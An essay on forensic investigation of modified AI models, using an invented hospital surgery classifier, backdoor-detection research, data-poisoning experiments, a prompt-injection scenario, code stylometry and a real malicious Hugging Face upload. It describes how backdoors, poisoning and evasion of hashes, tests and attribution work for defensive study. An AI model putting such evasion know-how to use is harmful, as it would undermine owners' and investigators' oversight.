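# Attributing a modification to an AI model: who changed it, whether it was authorised, and how far it altered the intended behaviour

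## What an investigator must establish about a changed model

AI model forensics is the part of digital forensics that deals with AI models after something has gone wrong. An investigator tries to find out whether somebody changed a model, who did it, whether that person had permission, and how the change affected the model's behaviour. The field is young, and much of its literature consists of proposals and invented cases. In real cases, investigators also tend to lack some of the evidence that would settle these questions: the training data, the training code, and an earlier copy of the model for comparison.

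*On Exploring the Sub-domain of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model Forensics* (Edwards, McCullough and colleagues, 2022) describes an invented case in which a hospital uses an AI model to decide who needs surgery. The model takes in a patient's age, symptoms, quality of life, medical and family history and test results, and recommends microsurgery, radiosurgery (focused radiation instead of an incision) or observation. For a while it helps the staff make good decisions. Then it suddenly starts to give bad advice, several patients die, and the hospital hires a digital forensic investigator.

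Edwards and colleagues list what an investigator has to determine: what the model's makers originally intended it to do, who modified it, whether that person was authorised, what the modification was, and how far it moved the model from its makers' intent. Authorisation means permission for that specific change from someone entitled to give it, and examining the model cannot reveal it. Access is not evidence of permission either, since a technician may be able to change a model without being allowed to. Any record of the intended behaviour will be in design documents, tests and contracts. The modification and its effects do leave marks in the model, but an investigator can recognise them only by comparing the model with something else, ideally a known-good version, meaning an earlier copy whose origin and integrity the investigator can establish.

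Edwards and colleagues suggest that authorship analysis, which infers who wrote a program from traces in the code, may help with some of the questions, but they concede that the exact methods for answering them "need to be established".

One of the four, Ibrahim Baggili, had helped to name the wider field three years earlier in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* (Baggili and Behzadan, 2019). The paper defined AI forensics as the scientific and legal tools, techniques and protocols for extracting, collecting, analysing and reporting digital evidence about failures in systems that use AI. Its list of questions was broader, covering what sequence of events led to the failure, where it took place, whether malice lay behind it, who was responsible and whether it could have been prevented, but not whether anyone had permission to change the model. The paper also held the new field to the standard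 that US courts have applied to expert evidence since 1993. Judges consider whether a method has been tested, has a known error rate, has been published and peer reviewed, and is generally accepted by the relevant scientists. Methods that are not yet established will struggle to meet any of these criteria.

### What can change in a model

The hospital's model is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. A training procedure adjusted a large collection of numbers, the weights, until the model's outputs fitted past cases. These weights, rather than hand-written rules, determine what the model recommends for a given patient. The developer saves them to a model file, usually with the architecture (the arrangement of layers that the calculation passes through) and some metadata. Each software framework has its own formats, and most let the developer save either the whole model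 or only parts of it.

Changing a model takes much less effort than building one. In fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model, called the base model, further on a smaller set of data. A hospital might do this legitimately to adapt a model it bought to its own patients, and an intruder could use the same commands to make the model recommend the wrong operation. Language models also usually work under a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Anyone who can edit that text can alter the model's advice without changing its weights. "Modification" therefore has to cover changes to the weights, the model file, and the instructions and code that steer the model.

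The standard check for a changed file is a hash, a short value computed from the file's contents. According to NIST, the US standards institute, changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different value. Edwards and colleagues recommend that an owner compute hashes of all models in production, keep them offline in a read-only database, and regularly compare the running models against them. Baggili and Behzadan thought hashes more reliable than watermarks, which are marks that a developer trains into a model to prove ownership, because an adversary may tamper with or forge a watermark.

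A matching hash is strong evidence that a file is unchanged. A mismatch is much less informative, because model files often change for routine reasons. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (2024), a study of models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, includes several examples. The maintainers of Falcon-40B, a language model, added the number of layers and attention heads to its configuration file. Somebody added a file in a newer format to a compressed version of the Vicuna model. The repository of another model, Camel-5B, gained a list of the software packages it needs. The Falcon and Camel commits did not touch the weights, and the Vicuna commit presumably stored the same weights in a different format. After a mismatch, the investigator therefore still has to compare the weights number by number, which requires a copy of the earlier model and not just its hash.

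### Six explanations for the bad advice

Before weighing explanations for a change, the investigator needs some basic facts. Edwards and colleagues start with where the model runs, who has access to it and to the machine it runs on, and whether that machine has up-to-date protection. If a cloud company hosts the model, that company holds most of the evidence. The investigator then examines the model file. Its first lines often identify the framework in readable text, though Edwards and colleagues warn against relying on the header or the file extension alone. The date of the last modification is a starting point for working out whether an adversary or a legitimate user made it.

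According to *Model persistence*, part of the official documentation for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, loading a file in the common pickle format can execute arbitrary code. An investigator who loads the suspect model may therefore run code planted by an attacker, and should load only a copy of the evidence, on an isolated machine.

Edwards and colleagues offer six hypotheses. Three assume malice: somebody replaced the model, somebody gradually modified and poisoned it, or it was malicious from the start but that part of it lay dormant. The three benign ones are an update to the libraries the model depends on; a fault, following a recent code change, in the code that prepares patient data; and new input features that made the model less accurate. Edwards and colleagues name a trace only for replacement, namely a download command such as wget or git clone in the system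 logs, which might lead to the repository the new model came from. An investigator can infer the traces of the other five from how each fault would arise.

| Hypothesis | Log or file date | Hash of the model file | Test that would separate it | If data, code and earlier versions are missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright replacement (malicious) | Download command in system or network logs; new file date close to the first bad advice | Differs from the stored value | Compare the weights with the known-good version; expect little resemblance | Logs may still settle it. Without them it looks like poisoning or a routine retraining |
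| Gradual poisoning (malicious) | Repeated training runs or saves | Differs, several times over if someone kept a series | Run successive versions on the same patients and look for a decline | Looks like replacement, or like new features that lowered accuracy |
| Malicious from the start, dormant (malicious) | Nothing new | Matches | Search for an input pattern that sets off the bad advice | Looks like an honest flaw from training, even once the pattern turns up |
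| Library or dependency update (benign) | Package installation shortly before the trouble | Matches | Run the same file under the old library versions | Still separable if the investigator can learn which versions ran before |
| Faulty data preparation after a code change (benign) | Entry in the code repository | Matches | Prepare a few patients' data by hand and feed them in directly | Hard to tell from a dormant flaw unless the logged inputs look wrong |
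| New features that lowered accuracy (benign) | Training run and, with luck, a change request | Differs | Compare accuracy with and without the new features | Extra inputs in the file hint at it, but poisoned training data remains possible |

A hash comparison shows only whether a model file has changed, and a model can contain malicious modifications whether or not its hash matches. A file with a dormant backdoor will match if the backdoor was already there when the reference hash was recorded, and even well-meant retraining will cause a mismatch.

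The labels also conflate motive with authorisation. "Benign" describes a motive, but a technician who updates a library without asking anyone has acted both benignly and without authorisation. If patients died, the missing permission would matter to the hospital's lawyers. The six labels don't cover every case either. A model can work exactly as its makers built it and still give harmful advice, for instance because the patient population has changed since training.

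The library hypothesis is the easiest to test, so it is probably worth testing first. Scikit-learn doesn't support loading a model under a different version of the library from the one that trained it, and its developers warn that doing so can produce "different and unexpected results". When the versions don't match, the library raises a warning from which a user can recover the version that saved the file. An investigator can then install that version and run the same patients' data through the same model, without needing the training data or an earlier copy of the model.

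The same documentation advises anyone who may want to rebuild a model later to keep a snapshot of the training data, the source code, the versions of all dependencies, and the model's test score. Edwards and colleagues expect an investigator to lack much of this. They write that the file will reveal the architecture, the parameters and the input features, but that the investigator may not have the training and test data, the code that generated the model, or its previous versions. Without these, gradual poisoning and a clumsy retraining would look the same, because the only evidence of either would be a recent file date and a model that gives bad advice.

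### How much testing reveals

The dormant hypothesis has received the most research funding. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI from 2020 to find hidden backdoors in models after training, without needing the training data. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights. It is fast and works best on smaller models when the analyst has a reference set of other models, but it is much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find the input that would activate the backdoor. It was arguably the more successful approach in the programme's competitions, but it takes a great deal of computation.

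A surgery classifier is small by current standards, so the hospital's investigator would have a fair chance of detecting a modification. The chance is lower for large language models, for which Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible.

They also found that models develop "natural" trojans by themselves when they learn a wrong shortcut from the training data, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker can potentially exploit such a weakness just like a planted one. This makes malice harder to prove. An investigator who finds a pattern that makes the classifier recommend needless surgery may have explained the deaths, but still doesn't know whether anybody put the pattern there.

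Testing seems more promising for the hypotheses in which somebody retrained the model, but the choice of test matters a lot. In *Towards AI Forensics*, Schneider and Breitinger (2020) tried testing on a fictitious delivery drone that drops its parcel when its camera recognises a certain kind of image. They trained 30 small image classifiers in each of three conditions. The first group received ordinary training data. In the second, the attacker's images replaced the legitimate ones that should trigger the drop. In the third, the training data included both the attacker's images and the legitimate ones, so that either kind would trigger the drop.

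The overall error rate was 0.44 in all three groups, so a check of general accuracy alone would have passed every tampered model. On the legitimate images for the drop alone, the error was 0.40 for the untampered networks and 0.99 for those with replaced images, which makes that kind of tampering immediately detectable. The networks with added images scored 0.42, so this test would have missed them. Their tampering showed only on pictures resembling the attacker's, which triggered the drop in about 57% of cases, against 1% in the untampered networks.

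To run that last test, an investigator has to guess the attacker's goal. Schneider and Breitinger suggest running large sets of unlabelled images through the model, including some connected with the incident, and looking for sets that trigger the suspicious action unusually often. This worked on average, but results varied widely between networks. The experiment was modest. An error rate of 0.44 is poor for a classifier, as they admit, and they assumed that the investigator already had public data much like the data used to train a normal drone. Still, the warning also applies to the hospital, where a classifier could keep its overall accuracy while giving badly wrong advice to one group of patients, and only a test on that group would show it.

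Schneider and Breitinger raise the further difficulty that an attacker can restore the original model after the act. The seized model's hash then matches and its weights are unaltered, so no test of it can reveal the change, and the only evidence is whatever the logs retained.

### Three investigators, one incident

So far the hospital's investigator has had the model file to work with. Many investigators don't, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, think this is the fact around which the whole field should organise itself. With white-box access, an investigator holds the weights, the training and fine-tuning data, and the records of the process that produced the model. Grey-box access means the deployment without the model's insides: logs, prompts, settings and records of what the system did. A black-box investigator sees only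 inputs, outputs and timing, and has to ask the model's owner for anything more. (Schneider and Breitinger use the same three terms differently. For them white-box means having the source code, and grey-box means having a compiled model whose use of memory one can observe.)

Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented incident to explain the effect of access. A regulated financial advisory firm uses an assistant that runs on another company's language model. The assistant has a system prompt, a document store it retrieves information from, each customer's history, and a tool that can carry out transactions subject to policy checks. Over several weeks it begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and it eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. Somebody may have poisoned the fine-tuning data, corrupted an entry in the document store, or slipped hostile instructions into the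 assistant's input (a prompt injection). A model update or a weakness in the transaction tool's checks could also be the cause.

The model's supplier has white-box access, so it can trace the steering to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data, and it reports this with high confidence. The advisory firm can't look inside the model, but its logs show that the policy checks ran as configured, and it finds that the suspicious entry in the document store doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself. This supports a medium-confidence finding about how the harm came through the deployment. An outside regulator has only reported outputs. It uses them to build a surrogate, an approximate copy of the model, and can show that the harmful advice was systematic. Its conclusion gets low confidence because it can't tell whether the cause lay in the model or its inputs, and the supplier has updated the model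 by then.

This is a persuasive illustration but limited evidence, because Dehghantanha and Homayoun wrote the incident and assigned the confidence levels themselves. They caution that the white-box techniques, such as attributing an output to particular training examples, are often approximate in large models and should count as indicators, not as automatic proof of a cause. The investigators in the story identify the poisoned examples with high confidence, but they never find out who added them or whether that person was authorised to edit the fine-tuning data.

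Real access also does not divide neatly into three levels, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge. An investigator may have the weights but not the training data, which is roughly the position of the investigator Edwards and colleagues describe.

These questions become harder to answer as evidence disappears, so digital investigators traditionally secure the most short-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose such an order for AI systems, starting with the contents of the processor's memory, which may not survive a single request, and the full text the model received, including the system prompt. Logs and document stores come next, followed by weights and training data, which last longest. The model's supplier usually holds this durable evidence, which is often the best for explaining where a change came from, while the people who first suffer the harm have only the short-lived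 evidence. Logging helps, and the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically once its rules for those systems apply.

If the supplier updates the model between the incident and the investigation, an outside investigator will examine a different model from the one that caused the harm, often without knowing it. No log can fix this. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact version, configuration and context that produced it. They say the field still lacks this, and they call their overall procedure a first scaffold, "not a validated standard".

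### Which questions have working methods

Access determines what evidence an investigator can collect, but not whether anyone knows how to analyse it. To find out, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field question by question in *FALC* (Forensic AI Life Cycle). They began with 20 existing descriptions of how organisations develop AI systems, picked out the steps, and searched the literature for the traces each step leaves behind, from contracts to training logs. They considered the list complete once at least three further publications had added nothing to it. They grouped the steps into seven stages: governance and quality assurance, data acquisition, data preparation, model development, model integration, deployment, and use. The stages have no fixed order, so that investigators don't skip one on the assumption that the crime happened earlier.

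For each stage, the researchers looked for at least one example of a crime and derived the questions an investigator would face. They then paired the questions with traces and rated each pair by whether established techniques suffice or need adapting, or whether no technique exists yet.

Investigators can use established techniques to determine who is accountable, because the evidence is in policies, licences, design documents, audits and test results, which they already know how to read. They can also use these techniques to date the first abnormal behaviour and to determine, from deployment records and packaged copies of the software, whether somebody replaced the model during deployment. Finding alterations in training data requires adapted methods, because there is too much data to inspect by hand and automated anomaly detection is still too unreliable.

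Investigators need new techniques to work out a model's intended purpose and capabilities from the model and its code, predict how a given set of data will affect the resulting model, and judge the effect of altered training settings. Staeves and colleagues sensibly attribute this need to the fact that developers still train models largely by trying different configurations and keeping the one that works best, so a particular choice doesn't reliably show what the developer intended. Investigators can rarely tell from behaviour alone whether someone introduced a property deliberately or it emerged by accident. Methods for explaining a model's outputs don't yet solve this problem, because their uncertainty is unquantified and they would be hard to defend in court.

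The practical advice drawn from these ratings is to start with documents such as governance records and version histories. They need no special techniques to examine, and they help to date and corroborate findings from elsewhere. Examining the model itself is often best left as a last resort.

Checking the records before examining the model seems clearly right for the question of authorisation. At the hospital, it would mean reading the change requests, audit reports and code history before anyone examines the weights. Design documents may also help establish intent, which looks hopeless to determine from the model alone, because they state what the makers wanted the system to do. Records are less useful against an intruder, since they cover only changes that people were willing to write down, and someone who plants a backdoor won't file a change request. A changed hash with no matching paperwork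 would be suspicious, but somebody would then have to examine the model.

Staeves and colleagues also criticise the 2019 definition of AI forensics because it covers only failures, and so leaves out an AI system that worked perfectly as the tool of a crime. The definition also leaves out a model that someone altered without permission but that hasn't misbehaved yet.

They acknowledge that their ratings rest on judgement. They derived the scheme conceptually, from mostly English-language literature, and expect questions to move between categories as techniques mature. They tested it on a single case, the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian. All 30 AI-related traces they found in the investigation's public files fitted into the scheme. But 26 of those belong under governance and quality assurance,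 such as the company's seat-belt policy and hiring standards, and the other four come from the car's operation. None comes from training data, model development or deployment, and nobody had tampered with the car's software, so the ratings have yet to be tested on a modified model.

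## Finding the author of program code, and what carries over to model files

An investigator at the hospital may establish that somebody retrained the surgery classifier without knowing who did it. Edwards and colleagues suggest looking for that person with authorship analysis, which comes from software forensics, an older branch of digital forensics. This analysis works well on some kinds of code because programmers have recognisable habits. But a model file consists mostly of weights, so it isn't obvious that anyone's habits survive in it.

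### The four tasks of software forensics

Spafford and Weeber (1992), in *Software Forensics*, asked whether the code that viruses and intruders leave on a computer could identify the culprit. They compared the problem to handwriting analysis, which relies on features that vary little within one person's writing but a lot between people, and they expected programs to contain such features too. Programmers differ in how much they comment, from a paragraph above each function to nothing at all. Many have favourite names for throwaway variables, such as "junk" or "ii". One of the two researchers had a former colleague who consistently misspelled "separate", so a prompt asking for values "seperated by a blank" was a fairly certain sign that he had written the program. Spafford and Weeber thought recurring bugs were especially good evidence, because programmers tend to keep making mistakes that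 rarely cause trouble.

Much of this disappears when a programmer compiles the program, translating its text (the source code) into instructions a processor can run. Compilation removes comments and layout, and usually names as well. The choice of algorithms and data structures often survives. Spafford and Weeber gave the example of the Internet Worm, which spread between computers in 1988 and kept its data in long linked lists that were slow to search. A correspondent later told one of them that the worm's author, Robert T. Morris, had learned Lisp, a language built around lists, in his first course on data structures. They thought this coincidence too weak to justify any specific action, though it might reinforce other evidence.

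Gray, Sallis and MacDonell (1997), in another paper called *Software Forensics*, divided the work into four tasks. Author discrimination means deciding whether one person or several wrote some pieces of code, without having to name anyone. Author identification means estimating how likely it is that a particular person wrote the code, usually by comparing it with that person's other programs. Author characterisation means inferring something about an unknown writer, such as education or personality. Intent determination means judging whether code that did damage was malicious or a mistake. They extended this task to negligence, which an analyst might suspect if the code is much less careful than the programmer's usual work.

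Suppose the hospital's investigator finds the script that retrained the classifier. Discrimination might show that its writer did not write the hospital's other training scripts. With code samples from each technician, identification might link the script to one of them. If nobody matched, characterisation might still suggest that the writer knew a lot about statistics and little about medicine. To assess intent, the investigator would judge whether a line that swapped two of the classifier's labels looked like a mistake.

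A later article, also called *Software forensics*, by MacDonell, Buckingham and colleagues (2002), lists the legal disputes in which such findings could matter: software theft, plagiarism, liability for failed software, computer fraud and attacks. None of the four tasks covers authorisation, so proof that a technician wrote the script would not show whether a manager had asked for it.

Gray and colleagues did not claim to know whether any of this was accurate enough for court. They wanted a way to quantify the strength of the evidence, and they wondered how well programmers could hide their style or mimic someone else's. Later researchers have tested accuracy and disguise, mostly for identifying who wrote a program.

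### How code stylometry works

Code stylometry is the statistical version of this comparison. Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015), in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, tested it on entries to Google Code Jam, an international programming contest. The contest suits this test because everyone solves the same problems. In an ordinary software project, one person might write the user interface and another the network code, and a classifier could tell them apart by what their code does rather than by its style. The main experiment used nine C++ solutions from each programmer, averaging about 70 lines each.

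The researchers first turned each file into a long list of numbers. Some described layout, such as the proportion of tabs and whether an opening brace gets its own line. Others counted words and keywords. The rest came from the syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of a program nest inside each other. For example, a function might contain an "if" statement, which contains a comparison and an instruction to return a value. Reformatting the file or deleting its comments doesn't change the tree, and a programmer's preference for deeply nested code is easy to measure from it. The numbers that best distinguished one programmer from another were counts of how often one kind of element sat directly beneath another in the tree.

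This gave about 120,000 features for 250 programmers. With so many, a rare word can single out one person by pure chance, so the researchers kept only features that helped to tell the programmers apart. Their criterion was information gain:

IG(A, M) = H(A) − H(A | M)

H(A) is the uncertainty about the author, in bits, before the analyst looks at the code, and H(A | M) is the uncertainty that remains once the analyst knows the value of feature M. For 250 equally likely programmers, H(A) is about 8 bits. A habit that half of them always show and the other half never show would remove one bit, so eight such independent habits could in principle identify one person. Real habits are much less regular, and the researchers ended up with 928 features. Of these, 44% came from the syntax tree and only 1% from layout, although the researchers had defined only six layout features.

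They then trained a random forest of 300 decision trees. Each tree learns from a random sample of files with known authors, then votes for one programmer as the author of a new file. The programmer with the most votes is the answer, and their share of the votes indicates confidence. In each test, the researchers trained the forest on solutions to eight of the nine problems and used it to identify who wrote each solution to the remaining problem.

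With 250 programmers, the classifier named the right author for 95% of the files. For 1,600 programmers, the paper gives 94% in its summary and 92.83% in its detailed results, and the second figure is safer to rely on. Random guessing would succeed less than 0.1% of the time. Style also seems fairly stable over time, since a classifier trained on 25 programmers' entries from 2012 correctly attributed 24 of 25 files from 2014. More skilled programmers were easier to recognise, so the method may be less reliable when the suspect is a beginner.

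The contest also makes attribution easier, because each file normally has one author, who wrote it quickly and didn't have to follow a company's style guide. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues acknowledge that they had not tested code by several people. In a preliminary test on 229 Python programmers, using only features from the syntax tree, accuracy was 54%. Most training scripts for AI models are written in Python, so that figure may be closer to what the hospital's investigator could expect.

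### Compiled programs and real-world code

An attacker may leave only a compiled program. In *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (2015, revised for a 2018 conference), Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that such programs retain enough style to identify who wrote them. They ran each program through a disassembler, which lists the processor's instructions, and a decompiler, which reconstructs approximate source code with its own syntax tree. They selected 53 of about 705,000 features. To check that these didn't just fit one group of people, they tested them on a different set of 100 programmers and reached 96% accuracy.

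They also tried to explain why this works even though a decompiled program often looks very different from the original. The stylistic features of the two had an average similarity of only 0.35, on a scale where 1 means identical. But when a classifier predicted the original features from the decompiled ones, the average similarity between its predictions and the original features was 0.81. So compilation changes a programmer's style in a fairly regular way and destroys less of it than it seems to.

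| Code | Candidates | Correct attributions | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ source, everyone solving the same nine problems | 250 | 95% | Caliskan-Islam and colleagues |
| C++ source, problems from several years | 1,600 | 93% | Caliskan-Islam and colleagues |
| Python source, syntax features only | 229 | 54% | Caliskan-Islam and colleagues |
| Compiled contest programs | 100 | 96% | Caliskan and colleagues |
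| Compiled contest programs | 600 | 83% | Caliskan and colleagues |
| Compiled contest programs, strongest optimisation | 100 | 89% | Caliskan and colleagues |
| Compiled code from GitHub projects | 50 | 65% | Caliskan and colleagues |

The GitHub result is the most relevant to an investigator. The researchers chose projects that only one person had committed code to, and checked by hand for obvious copying. Accuracy still fell to 65%, even though there were fewer suspects than in any other experiment in the table. The researchers attribute the drop to code from libraries and third parties and to the small number of samples per person. AI developers also reuse a lot of code, and Edwards and colleagues expect this to make authorship analysis difficult even when an AI program's source code is available.

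Caliskan and colleagues also assumed that the analyst knows the programmer's compiler and its settings, and they did not test heavily disguised programs. For malware, they thought stylistic analysis could contribute to attribution but was unlikely to provide a "smoking gun".

### Closed and open lists of suspects

All the figures in the table come from closed-list tests, in which the true author is always on the list and the classifier has to pick someone from it. These conditions match a dispute in which two people each claim to have written a program. In 60 simulated disputes of this kind, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues attributed every file correctly. After a break-in, however, the culprit may be someone nobody has thought of. If the culprit isn't on the list, the classifier will pick an innocent person.

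With an open list, the classifier can also reject every candidate, usually when none of them receives a minimum share of the votes. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested this with 30 programmers on the list and a minimum of 15%. They gave the classifier 420 files by 30 people who were not on the list. No candidate received more than 14.7% of the votes for any file, so the rule rejected all 420 attributions. Of the 150 attributions for new files by people who were on the list, it rejected only six, four of them correct.

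The margin between 14.7% and 15% looks unreliable, and the later experiment on compiled programs supports that suspicion. Caliskan and colleagues trained a classifier on 100 programmers and tested it on 900 files by 100 others. The outsiders' files received 40% of the votes on average, so a 15% threshold would probably have accepted many of them. The researchers needed a threshold of about 72% to be right 90% of the time across outsiders and insiders together. An investigator therefore can't take a threshold from a published paper. Each set of suspects and each kind of code needs a new one, and finding it requires files by people known to be innocent.

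Sometimes there is only one suspect. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues simulated this by training a classifier to separate one programmer, called Mallory, from a mixed group of eight others. They then tested it on files by Mallory and by an outsider who was not among these nine programmers. Across 80 such trials, the classifier recognised all of Mallory's files but also attributed about 18% of the outsiders' files to her.

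If those rates held in a real investigation, a match would multiply the odds that Mallory wrote the code by about 5.6 (1 divided by 0.18). Suppose that, before the match, ten people including Mallory were equally likely to have written it. The match would raise the probability that she did from 10% to about 38%. That would be a good reason to search her computer, but she would still be more likely innocent than guilty. In 1992, Spafford and Weeber imagined roughly this use, in which analysing the code would identify a suspect and searching the suspect's storage media would provide the proof.

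### Disguise, imitation and planted clues

These experiments mostly assume that programmers aren't trying to hide their identity. When Caliskan-Islam and colleagues ran the code of 20 programmers through a commercial tool that renames variables and strips out spacing and comments, accuracy barely changed. A more drastic tool, which turns each function into a small interpreter with its own instructions, reduced accuracy from 96% to 67%. It also made the programs nine times slower and impossible to read, which would rule it out for an open-source project but might not deter an attacker.

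Imitation is a bigger problem for an investigator than concealment, because it can implicate someone else. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues foresaw that a programmer could add useless code in another person's style. They thought this would be trivial to resolve if an analyst checked the classifier's decision, presumably because the useless code would stand out.

Quiring and colleagues, in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (2019), developed an attack that is harder to spot. Their program searches for a series of small changes that misleads the classifier but preserves what the code does, such as replacing one kind of loop with another. Each change has to look plausible to a developer. On code by 204 programmers, the attack reduced the accuracy of attribution methods from over 88% to 1%. They could also make the classifier attribute code to an innocent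 programmer of their choice. *Adversarial Binaries for Authorship Identification* (2018) reports the same weakness in classifiers for compiled programs.

Spafford and Weeber expected a clever programmer to hide by using unfamiliar algorithms and data structures. This would make the program more likely to fail, so the programmer would have to test it more and would keep intermediate versions that investigators could find. An automatic tool that preserves the program's behaviour removes most of the added risk and testing, which undermines this reason for worrying less about disguise.

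Planted clues have also misled people outside the laboratory. In February 2018, malware known as Olympic Destroyer disrupted computer systems at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that the file contained a record of build tools identical to one in malware by Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea. But they compared the record with other evidence in the file and saw that it didn't match the tools actually used to build the program, so somebody had evidently copied it there. In 2020 US prosecutors charged officers of Russian military intelligence over the attack. Compiler traces, which were among the clues Spafford and Weeber recommended, are still useful, but anyone who knows that investigators look for them can forge them.

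AI systems that write code also make it harder to identify an author by style. Gray and colleagues noted in 1997 that programs sometimes generate source code from a programmer's higher-level instructions. A language model now does this from an ordinary request, and it chooses most of the names, comments and structure. If a technician asks a language model for a retraining script, the script's style may reflect the model more than the technician. Scripts from two technicians who use the same model may look alike, and neither may resemble the code that its technician previously wrote by hand.

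The contest experiments used entries from 2008 to 2014, so their accuracy figures don't apply to such scripts. People who edit the output heavily may still leave recognisable habits in it. Without heavy editing, a record of the requests would be much better evidence than the style of the output.

### From bullets to model files

Baggili and Behzadan called the equivalent problem for AI models "model ballistics". They wanted investigators to determine a suspicious model's type and which tools and individuals created it, much as ballistics experts try to establish the type and owner of a weapon used in a shooting. Edwards and colleagues later widened the term, in a definition they called tentative, to cover the framework and datasets behind a model, its intended purpose, and whether its behaviour complies with that purpose.

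They trace forensic ballistics back to a case in 1835, when investigators matched a bullet to a mould. They also mention camera ballistics, where an analyst matches a photograph to the sensor that took it. In both cases the evidence points to an object. The 1835 investigators could link the mould to a person because a suspect had it and then confessed. Model ballistics will probably work the same way. Analysts may learn a good deal from a model about the software and data that produced it, but they will need other evidence to link it to a person.

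Edwards and colleagues write that model files contain none of the code a programmer wrote, so without the source code it is difficult to tie a file to a specific author using current methods. Whether this is true depends on the file format.

A model file that stores only weights contains nothing for stylometry to analyse. A safetensors file, for example, consists of a short text header, which lists the names and sizes of the arrays and may include free-text notes, followed by the numbers. It has no loops, functions or comments, and the array names usually come from a published architecture.

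Other formats store more. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and these instructions can call functions. It normally refers to the model's components by name, including any that the developer defined and named. Edwards and colleagues list pickle as scikit-learn's format. They also reproduce the contents of a saved PyTorch model that classifies irises, which include readable names of libraries, parameters and function calls. Another format they list, PyTorch's TorchScript, stores a version of the model's program together with its weights.

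So the claim that model files contain no code is too general. The code they do contain is usually little help in identifying a person, because most of it comes from the framework. Anyone who saves a similar model with the same version of PyTorch will produce similar calls. The developer may contribute only a few names, far less than the eight 70-line contest entries the classifiers had for each candidate. Spafford and Weeber had already warned that a small amount of code might not support a comparison unless it contained something very unusual.

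The material around a model file often helps more. A configuration file records someone's choices, and the metadata may include the name of a tool, directory or organisation. On a platform such as Hugging Face, the repository's history shows which account uploaded each version and when. Baggili and Behzadan also recommend checking the modification history of the training data, which can help identify whoever is responsible for deliberate manipulation. These records are stronger evidence than style if the platform or employer keeps them, because an outsider can't easily alter them. But someone who controls a file can write anything in its metadata, and Baggili and Behzadan expect criminals to plant decoys and false evidence in AI investigations, as they do in other digital investigations.

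The account used to submit code also doesn't prove who wrote it. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues mention an investigation by the telecommunications company Verizon into unusual network traffic at an American firm, which found that an employee had been outsourcing her work to programmers in China. The firm's records would have named her as the author of their code. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues suggest that stylometry could expose such an arrangement by comparing an employee's recent code with code she is known to have written. If she had submitted only model weights, the investigators would have had no coding style to compare.

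### The Hugging Face model that contacted an outside address

In February 2024 JFrog, a software security company, reported a PyTorch model on Hugging Face with hidden code that ran when a user loaded the file. The code connected the user's computer to an outside address and would have let whoever was at the other end control the computer. The address belonged to a South Korean research network, and JFrog suggested that researchers might be behind the model. But it added that security researchers normally don't publish working attacks, and that this one contacted a real address.

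In this case, analysts could tell with high certainty what somebody had changed, because they could read the code in the file and see what it would do. They didn't need the training data, an earlier version or even the weights. The code could have done damage without changing any of the model's predictions, so no test of the model's accuracy would have revealed it.

The code also gives a stranger control of the user's computer, which no typing error would produce, so its writer must have meant it to work that way. The motive is less clear. A criminal looking for victims or a careless researcher trying to prove that the attack was possible could have uploaded the same file. The address fits a researcher, but it is weak evidence, because a person at a research institute can commit a crime and an intruder can use a compromised machine on a research network as a relay.

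The account and the address don't establish who wrote the code either. The account shows only that the uploader had its password. The uploader may have copied the code from someone else, and code for opening this kind of connection is short and widely available, which leaves little room for personal style. To get further, an investigator would need the platform's registration and login records and the network operator's logs. These might connect the account and the machine to the same person, or show that the two were unrelated.

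The upload itself may have been authorised, because account holders are entitled to upload files to their own repositories, but the users who downloaded the model had not agreed to let it take over their computers. At the hospital, by contrast, the main question would be whether the person who installed such a file had permission to replace the model.

### Which of the four tasks carry over

Discrimination carries over in a limited form. If two suspicious models share an odd directory name in their metadata and the same unusual settings, the same person or team may have produced both. A shared template would produce the same match, so the investigator would have to find out how common those settings are. Similar weights are evidence that one model may descend from the other, but tests of lineage give the same result whoever did the training.

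Author identification carries over worst when only a model's weights are available. A programmer chooses every line of a handwritten program, whereas a developer who trains a model chooses the data and settings, and the training procedure sets the weights. If two technicians ran the same script on the same data, their models would differ only because of random variation in training. If one technician trained two models on different data, the weights might have little in common. Both cases violate the requirement that a feature used to identify authors should vary little within one person's work and a lot between people.

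Intent is also harder to judge in an AI model. In a program, an analyst may be able to point to the line that deletes files. Edwards and colleagues observe that in a model the malice can lie in the parameters instead of the program's instructions. Without such a line, the investigator has to look for documents or test how the model behaves.

Characterisation seems to have the closest equivalent for model files. Weights reflect how somebody trained the model, though they may not reveal that person's education. For *Classifying the Classifier* (2020), Eilertsen and colleagues trained thousands of image classifiers with different datasets and settings, then trained further classifiers to infer these choices from the weights alone. The choices included the optimiser, the rule for adjusting the weights during training. The further classifiers inferred several of the choices much better than guessing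 would.

An investigator could use such a method much as Spafford and Weeber proposed to use traces of the compiler. If the hospital's classifier appeared to have been trained with an optimiser that only one of its technicians uses, this would support other evidence against that technician. It would be weak evidence by itself, because many people follow the same tutorials and keep a framework's default settings. The method also needs a large collection of comparable models with known settings. An investigator could train these for a small surgery classifier, but hardly for a large language model. In a fine-tuned model, much of what the weights reflect may be the base model's training, which someone else carried out.

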